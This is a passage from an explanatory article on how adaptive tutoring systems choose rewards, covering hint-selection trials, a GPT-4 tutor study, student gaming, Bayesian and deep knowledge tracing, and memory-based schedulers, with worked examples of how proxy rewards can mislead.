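The ability estimate comes from item response theory. It accounts for a question's difficulty, as Girard and colleagues' scale does, and also for how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students and how easy the answer is to guess. A student therefore cannot get a high estimate just by receiving easy questions. But the estimate covers the whole session, including answers the student gave before the help, which the help could not have affected.

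Success on the second attempt had almost no correlation with success on the next question (0.04). A single question is a noisy test, and the next one may cover a different fact. Schmucker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Prihar and colleagues (2022), which rewarded a bandit for success on the next question. Across 2,923 questions, the bandit did only slightly better than choosing help at random. Prihar and colleagues blamed a shortage of data, because each piece of help was used only 6.5 times on average.

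The measures could also favour different help for the same question. On one question about proteins in cell membranes, 31% of students who received no help were right on the second attempt. This rose to 77% with a lesson paragraph and 69% with a hint that "mono-" means single or alone, but fell to 26% with definitions of key words. Estimated ability at the end of the session was higher for students who saw the hint (0.20) than for those who saw the paragraph (0.09), but that difference could be due to chance.

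With the course designers, the researchers settled on a reward that combined two of the measures:

reward = 0.4 × (second attempt right) + 0.6 × (estimated ability)

where a right second attempt counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A student who is right on the second attempt and ends with an ability of 0.5 produces a reward of 0.70. A student who is wrong on the second attempt and ends with an ability of 1.2 produces 0.72. The aim was to help students with the question in front of them and also give them something they could use on later questions.

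### Why the narrower measure often trained a better policy

In preliminary experiments, Schmucker and colleagues found that, for the average question, training the policy on second attempts alone improved students' ability and session success the most. It worked better than rewarding session outcomes directly, even though the designers cared about the whole session.

The reason is noise, which also made the effect of Ruth's single video hard to detect in final test scores. A session's outcome depends on many questions besides the one the hint is for. For each biology question, the researchers compared the gap between the most and least effective help with how much the outcome varied between students. The last column below shows how many students would need to receive each of two pieces of help for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, based on the researchers' averages.

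| Measure | Gap between best and worst help | Variance between students | Students needed for each piece of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | 0.230 | 0.221 | 66 |
| Estimated ability | 0.302 | 3.621 | 620 |
| Session success | 0.042 | 0.084 | 750 |

The real difference is probably larger, because picking the best and worst of several noisy averages exaggerates the gap between them, especially for the noisiest measures. Across the six courses, the researchers found significant differences between pieces of help on 70.5% of questions when measuring second attempts, but on only 11.0% when measuring ability. About 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance even if the help had no effect.

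Suppose one of two hints raises second-attempt success by 10 percentage points and ability by 0.05, and 400 students have seen each hint. With the variances in the table, a system that compares second attempts will pick the better hint more than 99% of the time, while one that compares ability will pick it only about 64% of the time.

This advantage depends on the two measures usually agreeing. If the hint that helps more with the second attempt lowers ability by 0.05 instead, a system that compares second attempts will almost always choose the wrong hint. With 400 students per hint and effects of this size, second attempts are therefore the better training signal only if they favour the right hint on more than about 64% of questions. This threshold rises with the number of students. With 4,000 per hint, a direct comparison of ability would be right 88% of the time, so second attempts would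 have to favour the right hint on more than 88% of questions.

Schmucker and colleagues built this trade-off into their training method. For each question, the program chooses the help with the best second-attempt results, unless the help with the highest combined reward has a statistically significant advantage on that reward. Second-attempt results were needed as a fallback because ability accounts for about 97% of the variance in the combined reward, which makes it almost as noisy as ability alone.

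The researchers also looked separately at 178 biology questions where the help had shown significant effects on ability. They trained each policy on some of the sessions and estimated its results on the rest.

| Policy | Right on second attempt | Estimated ability | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random help | 50.1% | 0.146 | 80.6% |
| Trained on second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 | 81.6% |
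| Trained on session success | 57.3% | 0.237 | 81.7% |
| Trained on ability | 60.6% | 0.332 | 81.9% |
| Trained on the combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 | 82.0% |

Training on ability gave higher ability estimates on these questions, but results on second attempts were nearly seven points lower. The researchers had selected the questions for their effects on ability, which favours that policy. Even with these questions, training on session success barely raised the share of sessions completed, which was 81.7% compared with 81.6% for training on second attempts.

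### The live test

Schmucker and colleagues then compared the trained policy with random help in more than 166,000 live practice sessions during the spring and summer of 2023. The trained policy had higher averages in every course. The table gives its advantage in percentage points for second attempts and completed sessions, and in ability-scale units for ability.

| Course | Second attempts right | Estimated ability | Sessions completed |
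|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9.8 | 0.147 | 3.6 |
| Life science | 8.3 | 0.193 | 4.3 |
| Earth science | 6.5 | 0.152 | 3.5 |
| Physical science | 7.4 | 0.052 | 2.6 |
| Chemistry | 4.5 | 0.084 | 2.3 |
| Physics | 4.0 | 0.058 | 1.1 |

The ability gains in physics and physical science are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is convincing. The gains in ability and completed sessions suggest that the help had some use beyond the question it came with, so they matter more than the gains in second attempts.

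Random help is a weak baseline, since some of it did no better than showing nothing. The researchers also used old data to compare the biology policy with a rule of always showing a lesson paragraph. The policy did better on second attempts, 67.3% to 61.5%, but only 0.3 points better on completed sessions.

Some of the gain on second attempts probably came from making the question easier. In biology, the policy removed an option on 27% of multiple-choice questions and gave the first letter on about a third of the questions that required a typed answer. A student who guesses wrong on a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of guessing right the second time. If the system removes another wrong option, the chance rises to one in two, although the student has learned nothing more.

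All seven measures stopped at the end of the session, and the study had no delayed test. Most of the questions asked students to recall facts, so students may have remembered some of the help only long enough to use it a few questions later. The live test therefore shows that the policy improved practice, but not whether students knew more science a month later.

### Right answers with an AI assistant

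*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Turkey that examined what happens when high-school students lose the help they had during practice. Students used one of two assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

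The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and students practised problems with an assistant or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

| Average score | Books and notes | Unrestricted assistant | Assistant with safeguards |
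|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The unrestricted assistant raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The assistant with safeguards raised practice scores by 127%, but exam scores were about the same as with books alone. A system rewarded for correct answers in practice would rank the unrestricted assistant above books, even though students who used it did worse on the exam. It would rank the assistant with safeguards far above both, although students did not learn measurably more with it than with books alone.

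The question students most often asked the unrestricted assistant was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered practice scores substantially but had little effect on the drop in exam scores. The researchers concluded that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the assistant as a crutch, not because it had misled them. If so, a more accurate assistant would raise practice scores further, but students would still do worse on the exam.

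The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial's results reflect the effect of help rather than forgetting. They show that even an immediate test can reveal a bad reward if students take it without help. Students' own judgement could not replace the test, because those who had the unrestricted assistant did not think they had learned less.

A system can have this problem even without its own assistant, since students can paste its exercises into a chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problems on ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform. Word problems are easy to paste, while graph problems require students to work on a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

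The researchers found that the odds of a right answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised placement tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. If students had started at 60% right, those changes would mean about 53% with supervision and 74% without. The researchers could not see who used AI, and the supervised result is imprecise: the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. But a change in the course or the students would not easily explain why the two results moved in opposite directions, and training a policy on unsupervised answers would reward it for the rise as if teaching had improved.

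The same pattern appears outside adaptive platforms. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and found that AI use raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%, as reported by PPC Land (2026). The paper found the losses concentrated among students who finished their homework exceptionally fast and still got high marks. AI users who spent about as long on homework as other students lost little.

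### Streaks, guesses and hints

Some designers ask for several right answers in a row, so that one lucky guess or copied answer is not enough. Rules requiring three in a row are common in educational software, according to FutureEd. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested such a rule with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Some had to get three exercises right in a row before moving on, while others could move on after trying one. Students took a short test about a week later.

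In the first exercise, the rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row by 28.7 percentage points. By itself, however, it did not clearly improve results on the later test. Students under the rule attempted 4.6 more questions on average but got only 1.2 more right.

Extra attempts can produce a streak without any learning. A student whose chance of success stays at 60% will get three correct answers in a row within five questions 39% of the time and within ten questions 70% of the time. A policy rewarded for streaks could therefore earn more reward just by keeping students on the exercise longer.

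The trial also tested an AI tutor that guided students through their mistakes without giving direct answers. The tutor made students more likely to be right on their next attempt. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than students without it on material from the first exercise a week later. This difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that success after a mistake can be a useful signal when the help makes students work through the problem.

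Students can also get right answers by exploiting the software. Ryan Baker and colleagues studied this behavior in 2004 and called it "gaming the system". A student might click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or try each option in turn until the system accepts one. Schmucker and colleagues cite that research as evidence that gaming predicts how much students learn. This doesn't necessarily mean that gaming causes poor learning, because students who are already struggling have more reason to do it.

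Gaming can mislead a policy about every student, including those who work honestly. Suppose 30% of students rush and the rest read the help carefully, with these invented chances of success on the second attempt:

| Help | Students who rush | Students who read carefully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of the answer | 60% | 75% | 70.5% |
| Explanation | 25% | 85% | 67.0% |

A policy that gives everyone the same help would choose the first letter, although the 70% who read carefully do better with the explanation. If only 20% of students rushed, it would choose the explanation instead. The help careful students receive therefore depends on how many of their classmates rush, even though the explanation is better for them in both cases.

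Restricting what students can get from the help does not guarantee that they will use it well. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Students' messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and the typical student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A bare answer may be an honest attempt or a guess, and a reward based only on correctness does not distinguish between them.

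## Estimated skill gain as a reward

A system rewarded for correct answers gets the same reward whether an exercise taught the student something or the student could already do it. Some designers therefore reward estimated skill gain, the rise in the system's estimate of the student's skill after an activity. The system can calculate this reward without waiting for a test, but the reward is only as good as the knowledge-tracing model that produces the estimates.

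### How Bayesian knowledge tracing updates an estimate

Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) in the mid-1990s. The model has four parameters, which van de Sande (2013) sets out in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*:

- the prior, the probability that the student knows the skill before the first exercise
- the guess rate *g*, the probability of a right answer from a student who does not know the skill
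- the slip rate *s*, the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does
- the learning rate *t*, the probability that a student who does not know the skill learns it from one exercise

Each answer changes the estimate *p* in two steps. Bayes' rule first revises it in the light of the answer:

after a right answer: *p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer: *p*′ = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

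The model then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill from the exercise:

new estimate = *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*

Ruth's estimate for adding fractions is 0.40, with a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20. The learning rate is 0.10, half the rate in the earlier example.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Estimate after Bayes' rule | 0.750 | 0.077 |
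| Estimate after the learning step | 0.775 | 0.169 |
| Total change | +0.375 | −0.231 |
| Change due to evidence | +0.350 | −0.323 |
| Change due to assumed learning | +0.025 | +0.092 |

When Ruth answers correctly, nearly all of the rise in her estimated skill comes from evidence about what she already knew. Her estimated learning is greater after a wrong answer, because she probably still had something to learn, but the system's reward is negative.

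Three right answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.775, 0.945 and then 0.989, which is past the usual mastery threshold. Van de Sande shows that over a long run of wrong answers the estimate settles at (1 − *g*)*t* / (1 − *g* − *s*), which is 0.114 here, rather than at zero, because every exercise adds some assumed learning. Below that level, even a wrong answer raises the estimate. A student at 0.05 who gets an exercise wrong moves up to 0.106, and the system receives a reward. The guess and slip rates must also add up to less than 1, or right answers will lower the estimate.

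### Why the answers drop out of the expected reward

Before Ruth answers, the system can calculate the expected reward. Her estimate will average 0.48 × 0.775 + 0.52 × 0.169, or 0.46, a gain of 0.06. This gain exactly equals the probability that she does not know the skill (0.60) times the learning rate (0.10).

The same holds for any values of the four parameters. The evidence in a right answer raises the estimate and the evidence in a wrong answer lowers it, and when each change is weighted by its probability, the two cancel. In the table, 0.48 × 0.350 equals 0.52 × 0.323. The average of *p*′ is therefore *p*, and the average new estimate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*, so that

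expected gain = (1 − *p*)*t*

If the model is right, the answers contribute nothing to the expected reward. A policy that maximises expected gain on the next exercise picks the skill with the highest (1 − *p*)*t*, and between two exercises for the same skill, it picks the one with the higher learning rate *t*. The designers assumed or fitted that rate. If they gave an animated exercise a learning rate of 0.12 and a plain one 0.10, the system will choose the animated exercise.

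Ruth's answer cannot correct the reward for that same exercise, because she gives it before she can learn anything from the exercise. As long as the estimate of 0.40 was accurate, the average reward for the first exercise will be 0.06 even if the exercise teaches nothing. Only her later answers can show that this reward is wrong.

Designers usually fit the learning rate to old logs by finding the parameter values that best account for the recorded answers. The fitted rate depends mainly on how quickly success rises from one exercise to the next. With Ruth's parameters, a class would get 48% right on the first exercise, 52% on the second and 56% on the third. A faster rise gives a higher learning rate, whether the exercises caused the improvement or a teacher covered the topic that week.

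The guess rate has no effect on the expected gain either. A true-false question with a guess rate of 0.5 moves Ruth's estimate to 0.591 or 0.206, much less than the typed exercise does, but the average is again 0.46. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore scores the two questions equally, although the typed answer would provide far more information about what to assign next. A system that plans several steps ahead can take this difference into account.

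The student's answers affect which exercises the system chooses later. After a right answer, the expected gain from another addition exercise falls to 0.023, so the system will probably switch to another skill. After a wrong answer, it rises to 0.083, and the system tends to repeat the skill. For a student who never gets an exercise right, the expected gain stays near 0.089, close to the maximum for this skill, and the system may keep assigning exercises that don't help.

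Individual rewards are also noisy. Ruth's has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A planner can calculate the mean from the model, but a bandit that learns from one reward at a time would need nearly 10,000 students on each exercise to have an 80% chance of distinguishing learning rates of 0.10 and 0.12.

Standard BKT assumes that students never forget. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) uses a common variant that adds a probability *f* of losing a learned skill at each step. The expected gain becomes (1 − *p*)*t* − *pf*. With *f* at 0.02 and Ruth's learning rate, the expected gain is negative once the estimate *p* passes 0.83. If the model applies this step only when a student practises the skill, as many versions do, the reward discourages review of well-known skills, because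 each exercise adds a chance of forgetting.

### From predicted answers to an estimate of knowledge

Many recent recommenders replace BKT with a neural network. The original one, from *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015), is a recurrent network, which reads a student's answers in order and carries forward a list of numbers that summarises them. At each step it calculates

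*h*<sub>t</sub> = tanh(*W*<sub>hx</sub>*x*<sub>t</sub> + *W*<sub>hh</sub>*h*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b*<sub>h</sub>)

*y*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*W*<sub>yh</sub>*h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>y</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> encodes the latest exercise and whether the student got it right, *h*<sub>t</sub> is the running summary, and *y*<sub>t</sub> holds the predicted probability of a right answer for every exercise type. The function tanh maps each number to the range from −1 to 1. For Ruth's two skills, *x*<sub>t</sub> has four entries, one for each combination of skill and result. When she gets an addition exercise wrong, the entry for that combination is 1 and the others are 0.

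Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* so that the predictions fit students' next answers. If the network assigns a probability of 0.48 to a correct answer and the student answers correctly, the error is −ln 0.48, or 0.73. At a probability of 0.90, the error is 0.11. Piech and colleagues trained one such network on 1.4 million Khan Academy exercises of 69 types. Unlike BKT, deep knowledge tracing (DKT) can learn that success with one type of exercise predicts success with another, and it doesn't need labels for the skill that each exercise practises.

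DKT first attracted attention for its accuracy. On ASSISTments data, it rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best version of BKT. Badran and Preisach later tested a version of DKT built to keep answers from leaking into the inputs, and found a much smaller gap, 71% to 69%, on ASSISTments data from the same school year.

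The network has no quantity that represents knowledge. Its hidden numbers have no set meaning, and its outputs are predictions about answers. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) estimates a student's knowledge of each skill by averaging the predictions for all the problems the student answered in that skill. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (Ozyurt, Almaci and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a skill as the student's expected success rate over all questions on it.

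This number is on a different scale from a BKT estimate. With Ruth's parameters, predicted success is 0.90 for a student who certainly knows addition and 0.20 for one who certainly doesn't, so a rise of 0.06 in the BKT estimate adds 0.042 to predicted success. If a skill has mostly true-false questions, predicted success starts high, which leaves little room for a gain.

Running the network on every question after every exercise takes a lot of computation, so Ozyurt and colleagues trained theirs to output the average for a skill directly, using samples of 20 questions. The direct output was within 0.028 of the sampled average after this extra training, compared with 0.08 before it. This agreement between two outputs of one network doesn't show that either matches what students know.

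To choose an exercise, the system can run the network twice for each candidate, once assuming a correct answer and once assuming an incorrect one. Each run predicts the student's later success. The system averages the two predictions, weighted by the predicted probability of each answer, and picks the exercise with the highest average. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) calls such rules expectimax policies and notes that they can look one or several exercises ahead.

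Nobody sets a learning rate in DKT, but averaging over the two possible answers has much the same effect as in BKT. The expected gain is the network's prediction for students like Ruth who have just tried that exercise, minus its prediction for Ruth now. The network learned that difference from logs in which teachers, software or students chose the exercises. If a platform gave hard fraction problems mainly to students who were about to improve anyway, the network's estimate of the gain from those problems would include that improvement. Cheng and colleagues similarly criticize current evaluations for relying on predicted answers, which cannot isolate the gain that a recommended sequence causes.

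Piech and colleagues used their network to compare blocked and mixed practice on five ASSISTments skills. It predicted that students would know more after blocked practice, the reverse of what Rohrer and colleagues found when they tested seventh-graders a month later. The students and the material differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the network was trained to predict the next answer, not what students would remember in a month.

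### Four ways to turn an estimate into a reward

Designers who have an estimate still need a formula for the reward. Four are in use:

- Threshold: 1 point each time the estimate for a skill first passes a level such as 0.95.
- Rise: the estimate after each exercise minus the estimate before it.
- Share of a question bank: the proportion of all the system's questions that the model expects the student to get right.
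- Share of the possible gain: the rise over a whole session, divided by the largest rise that was possible.

They can differ on a single exercise. In this invented case, Ruth has time for one more exercise, and the course has a third skill, adding mixed numbers such as 1½ and 2¾. The guess and slip rates are the same as before.

| | Equivalence | Addition | Mixed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
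| Learning rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Questions in the bank | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Expected threshold reward | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected rise | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Expected increase in share of the bank | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Expected share of the possible gain, all three skills | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

The threshold reward selects equivalence, the question bank selects mixed numbers, and the other two select addition.

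The threshold makes the answers matter again, because the system is rewarded for a large rise in the estimate and not penalized for a fall. For a student at 0.80, a right answer lifts the estimate to 0.953 on a typed exercise but only to 0.890 on a true-false question. The expected rise is 0.02 for both, but the threshold reward is 0.76 for the typed exercise and 0 for the true-false question. A system with this reward selects exercises that settle whether a student knows a skill, which is useful for deciding when to move on but need not teach the student anything.

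Ozyurt and colleagues reward the system for each rise in the student's estimated skill. Over several exercises, the rises add up to the final estimate minus the first, so unless later rewards are discounted, the total doesn't depend on how the student gets there. The designers' main decision is which skills to include. Ozyurt and colleagues tried four options: every skill, the skill the student had practised most in the last ten exercises, one likely to come up next, and the weakest skill at each step. Rewarding gains in every skill encourages breadth, while rewarding gains in the weakest makes the system switch as soon as another skill falls behind.

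Their system recommended ten exercises to each of 2,048 students, and the network itself generated the students' answers. Students in the data got 78% of questions right, so the average estimate could rise by at most 0.22. The researchers report gains as a percentage of that limit, so a rise of 0.15 counts as 68%. Both random exercises and the exercises the students had really done produced little or no gain. The researchers conclude that tailored recommendations are needed. But the result would look the same if the trained policies had found sequences that raise the network's predictions more than they would teach a child.

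Other designers adjust the rise in average predicted success. In *Adaptive Learning Path Navigation Based on Knowledge Tracing and Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Saeedvand and Lai, 2023), the system divides the rise by the remaining distance to a goal. If the goal is 0.80, a rise of 0.01 that ends at 0.75 produces five times the reward of one that ends at 0.55. This fits the view that the last stretch is the hardest, and it gives the system an incentive to help students reach the goal.

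The formula also subtracts a penalty for repeating an exercise, but only when the gain is zero or positive. In a course with 100 exercises, a limit of 20 per student and a starting average of 0.50, an exercise that changes nothing receives a reward of −1.5 the first time the system recommends it. One that lowers the average by 0.001 receives about −0.33. As written, the formula therefore gives a slight loss a higher reward than no change.

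Chen and colleagues noticed that a right answer nearly always produced a positive gain, which made it hard for the system to tell the most useful exercises from the rest. The BKT table shows why this could happen, since most of the rise in estimated skill after a right answer comes from evidence about what the student already knew rather than from new learning. To address this, Chen and colleagues compared each result with the total reward the system expected from that student's current state.

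**The share of a question bank** gives most weight to the skills with the most questions, so whoever writes the questions also shapes the reward. Badran and Preisach use this share as the reward after every exercise. Because it measures the current level rather than the increase, an improvement counts again after each later exercise. Over their 140 exercises, an improvement at the tenth counts in 131 rewards, while one at the 130th counts in only 11. This favors quick, broad gains early on over slow groundwork.

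In a test on 24 simulated students, a reinforcement-learning policy achieved 24% of the possible gain with skill labels written by human experts, and 63% when a neural network added its own. Finer labels seem to have helped the policy find useful exercises, at least for these simulated students.

**The share of the possible gain** is the rise in estimated skill divided by the largest possible rise, the same form as the normalised learning gain on real tests. *Exploiting Cognitive Structure for Adaptive Learning* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2019) gives this reward once, at the end of a session, and gives 0 for every exercise before that. For a single student, the division doesn't change which sequence is best, because the largest possible rise is fixed when the session starts. When one policy learns from many students, however, training favours sequences that suit students who start near the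 top, because each point they gain adds more to the reward.

Rewarding the system only at the end lets it spend time on groundwork. One student in the data had failed five exercises in a row on completing the square. A recommender that imitated past sequences assigned more of the same, while Liu and colleagues' system went back to earlier topics before returning to the target. This was probably due more to a restriction on the system's choices than to the reward. It could choose only topics close to the last one on a map of prerequisites, and when the researchers removed this restriction, its score in a simulator built from real logs fell from 0.41 to almost 0.

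The choice of target skills can matter more than the formula. Cheng and colleagues scored ten-exercise sequences by the rise in estimated skill, both on a few target skills and on all the skills a student had not mastered. On a large set of Chinese mathematics data, one method gained 0.90 on the targets but lost 0.25 across all unmastered skills. They infer that focusing on specific targets can harm a student's broader knowledge. Ten exercises are unlikely to make a student forget that much, so some of the loss may be an error in the network's predictions. Another method gained 0.88 on the targets and 0.26 across all unmastered skills, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

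### Recent progress without a student model

The bandit of Clement and colleagues rewards recent change in a student's success rate, so it does not rely on assumed learning rates. When a student is stuck, BKT still predicts a gain from each further exercise, but the bandit's reward falls to zero and it switches to something else.

Estimating skill gain makes the reward noisier. Suppose the bandit compares the last four answers with the four before them, and a student has a steady 50% chance of success. The later four will contain more right answers than the earlier four 36% of the time, although the student has learned nothing. A longer window reduces the noise, but the bandit then takes longer to detect that a student has started or stopped improving. The reward also works only if the exercises within an activity are about equally hard, since a few hard ones followed by a few easy ones look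 like progress.

Clement and colleagues published a fuller account in 2015, with a study of about 400 schoolchildren aged seven and eight who were learning to make up sums of money. Members of the same group reported a randomised trial in 2024 with 265 children of that age. Children whose exercises were chosen by the bandit learned more than those who followed a hand-designed sequence. Some children could also make choices unrelated to the difficulty of the exercises, which helped with the bandit but did harm with the hand-designed sequence.

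These trials are better evidence than a rise in a model's own estimates, because they involved real children and compared the system with a sequence that a teacher might use. But they tested the whole system, including the limits that teaching experts had set on which activities the bandit could offer, so a different reward within the same limits might have done as well.

### Predicted recall at a later date

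Memory models bring time into the reward. BKT gives Ruth the same estimate tomorrow as next month, while a memory model predicts how her recall will fade. In 2016 Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder of Duolingo published a simple version called half-life regression. The predicted chance of recalling a word after Δ days is

*p* = 2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup>

where *h* is the word's half-life, the number of days until the chance falls to 50%. The model estimates *h* from the learner's past right and wrong answers and from the word itself.

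With such a model, a designer can reward the increase in predicted recall on a chosen date. The date affects what the system teaches. In an example with three invented words, one practice doubles each word's half-life.

| | New word | Familiar word | Well-known word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life before practice | 1 day | 4 days | 30 days |
| Half-life after practice | 2 days | 8 days | 60 days |
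| Increase in predicted recall after 7 days | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Increase in predicted recall after 30 days | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

If the test is next week, the system should practise the familiar word, much as Atkinson's rule chose *Anzug*. If the test is next month, a single practice helps the well-known word most, and practising the new word is worthwhile only if the system plans several practices. A designer who wants lasting knowledge therefore needs a late test date and a system that plans ahead; otherwise the system will neglect new material.

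Most schedulers in use follow simpler rules. Duolingo used half-life regression to find the words a learner was most likely to have forgotten and put those into practice sessions. This method targets the words with the weakest recall now and does not calculate which practice would help most later. Settles and Meeder found that their model predicted recall much better than earlier methods and raised daily engagement by 12% in a live experiment. The experiment did not test whether learners remembered more words.

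FSRS, a scheduler available in the flashcard program Anki, lets users choose a level of recall, often 90%, and shows each card again on the day its predicted recall falls to that level. This choice determines the workload. On the half-life curve, choosing 80% instead of 90% roughly doubles the time until the next review. More cards then fit into the same daily session, but the user fails each card more often.

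The best classroom evidence comes from a 2014 study by Robert Lindsey and colleagues. For a semester, 179 eighth-grade students of Spanish used review software that divided their time among three methods. The first covered only the current chapter, the second added the previous chapter for everyone, and the third used a memory model to choose material for each student. The model predicted recall from the material's difficulty, the student's ability and past practice, and the software favoured material whose predicted recall had dropped close to a set level. On an exam about a month after the semester, students remembered 16.5% more of the material reviewed with the personalised method than with the first method, and 10% more than with the second.

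Part of the advantage over chapter-by-chapter review came from spacing, which needs no model of the student, so the 10% gain is the better measure of what the predictions added. Unlike most gains in this field, it was measured with a delayed test of real students.

Memory models are also easier to check than estimates of skill. If a scheduler predicts that a student has a 90% chance of recalling a word after two weeks and shows the word again then, the student's first answer is a small delayed test of that prediction. These answers cover only the items the system has taught, in the form it taught them, so they test retention but not transfer.

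## Measurement error in knowledge tracing

Designers who reward estimated skill gain assume that the estimate rises when the student learns. It can also rise because the model is wrong about guessing, which skill an exercise practises, or how much students forget. Because these errors repeat with every student, a system that maximises the estimate will favour the exercises where they are largest.

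### Exercises that are easy to guess

Suppose a student does not know how to add fractions and learns nothing from the next exercise. The system's estimate is 0.40, and its model has the same parameters as Ruth's: a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10. A right answer moves the estimate to 0.775 and a wrong one to 0.169. The average updated estimate depends on how often the student actually guesses right.

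| Type of exercise | True guess rate | Average estimate afterwards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed answer | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| True or false | 0.50 | 0.47 | +0.07 |

The student learned nothing in any of these cases, but the true-false exercise earns the system a reward. Any exercise that such students get right more than 38% of the time will do the same.

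A bandit that learns from the rewards it receives will therefore choose true-false exercises more often, and a typed exercise has to teach a great deal to earn as much reward. Suppose it teaches the skill to three in ten of the students who try it. On the next typed exercise, the whole group will get 41% of answers right (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), while students who have learned nothing get 50% right on true-false exercises.

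A system that plans with the model has no such preference, because its expected gain does not depend on the guess rate. The answers still mislead it later, though. With these parameters, three right answers in a row always raise the estimate past 0.95, and the system then counts the skill as mastered and moves on. A student who only guesses has a 51% chance of getting three in a row within ten true-false exercises, compared with 5% for typed ones.

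Giving true-false exercises their own, correct guess rate of 0.50 only partly fixes the reward, which still favours exercises that provide weak evidence whenever the system has overestimated a student. For the student who learns nothing, the average reward from the true-false exercise falls to zero, but the typed exercise still gives −0.11. The starting estimate of 0.40 was too high for this student, and the typed exercise lowers it while the true-false exercise barely changes it.

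A slip rate that is set too low has the opposite effect. If an awkward answer box makes students who know the skill fail 30% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, one exercise raises their average estimate from 0.40 to 0.59 instead of 0.71. The reward then steers the system away from an exercise that may teach well.

### The same answers, different knowledge

Designers usually estimate the guess rate by fitting the model to past answers, but very different rates can fit the average results equally well. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave an example with three sets of parameters, all with a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05. The table's rows on success and the rise in knowledge are calculated from these parameters.

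| | No guessing | Some guessing | Frequent guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Know the skill at the first exercise | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Right on the first exercise | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Right on the tenth exercise | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Know the skill at the tenth exercise | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Average rise in knowledge | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Right on the second exercise, after a right first answer | 95% | 74% | 58% |

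A class with this success curve would produce more than twice as much estimated skill gain under the third set as under the first. If a course has some skills fitted with the first set and others with the third, the system will favour the skills with high guess rates, even though students improve equally on both kinds.

Beck and Chang called this an identifiability problem and concluded that even a large number of answers cannot show which set is right. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) showed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that this was a mistake and that, under mild conditions, only one set of parameters fits. The average success curve depends on three numbers, as van de Sande also found, so it cannot determine four parameters. But the logs also contain each student's sequence of answers, which distinguishes the three sets, as the last row of the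 table shows. Without guessing, a student who got the first exercise right must have known the skill and will almost certainly get the second one right.

The correction helps only if students learn the way BKT assumes, all at once and at a fixed rate. When Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to simulated students who learned in some other way, the best-fitting parameters contradicted their intended meanings. They call this remaining problem "semantic model degeneracy". A fitted slip rate of 0.6, for example, would mean that students who know a skill usually answer incorrectly.

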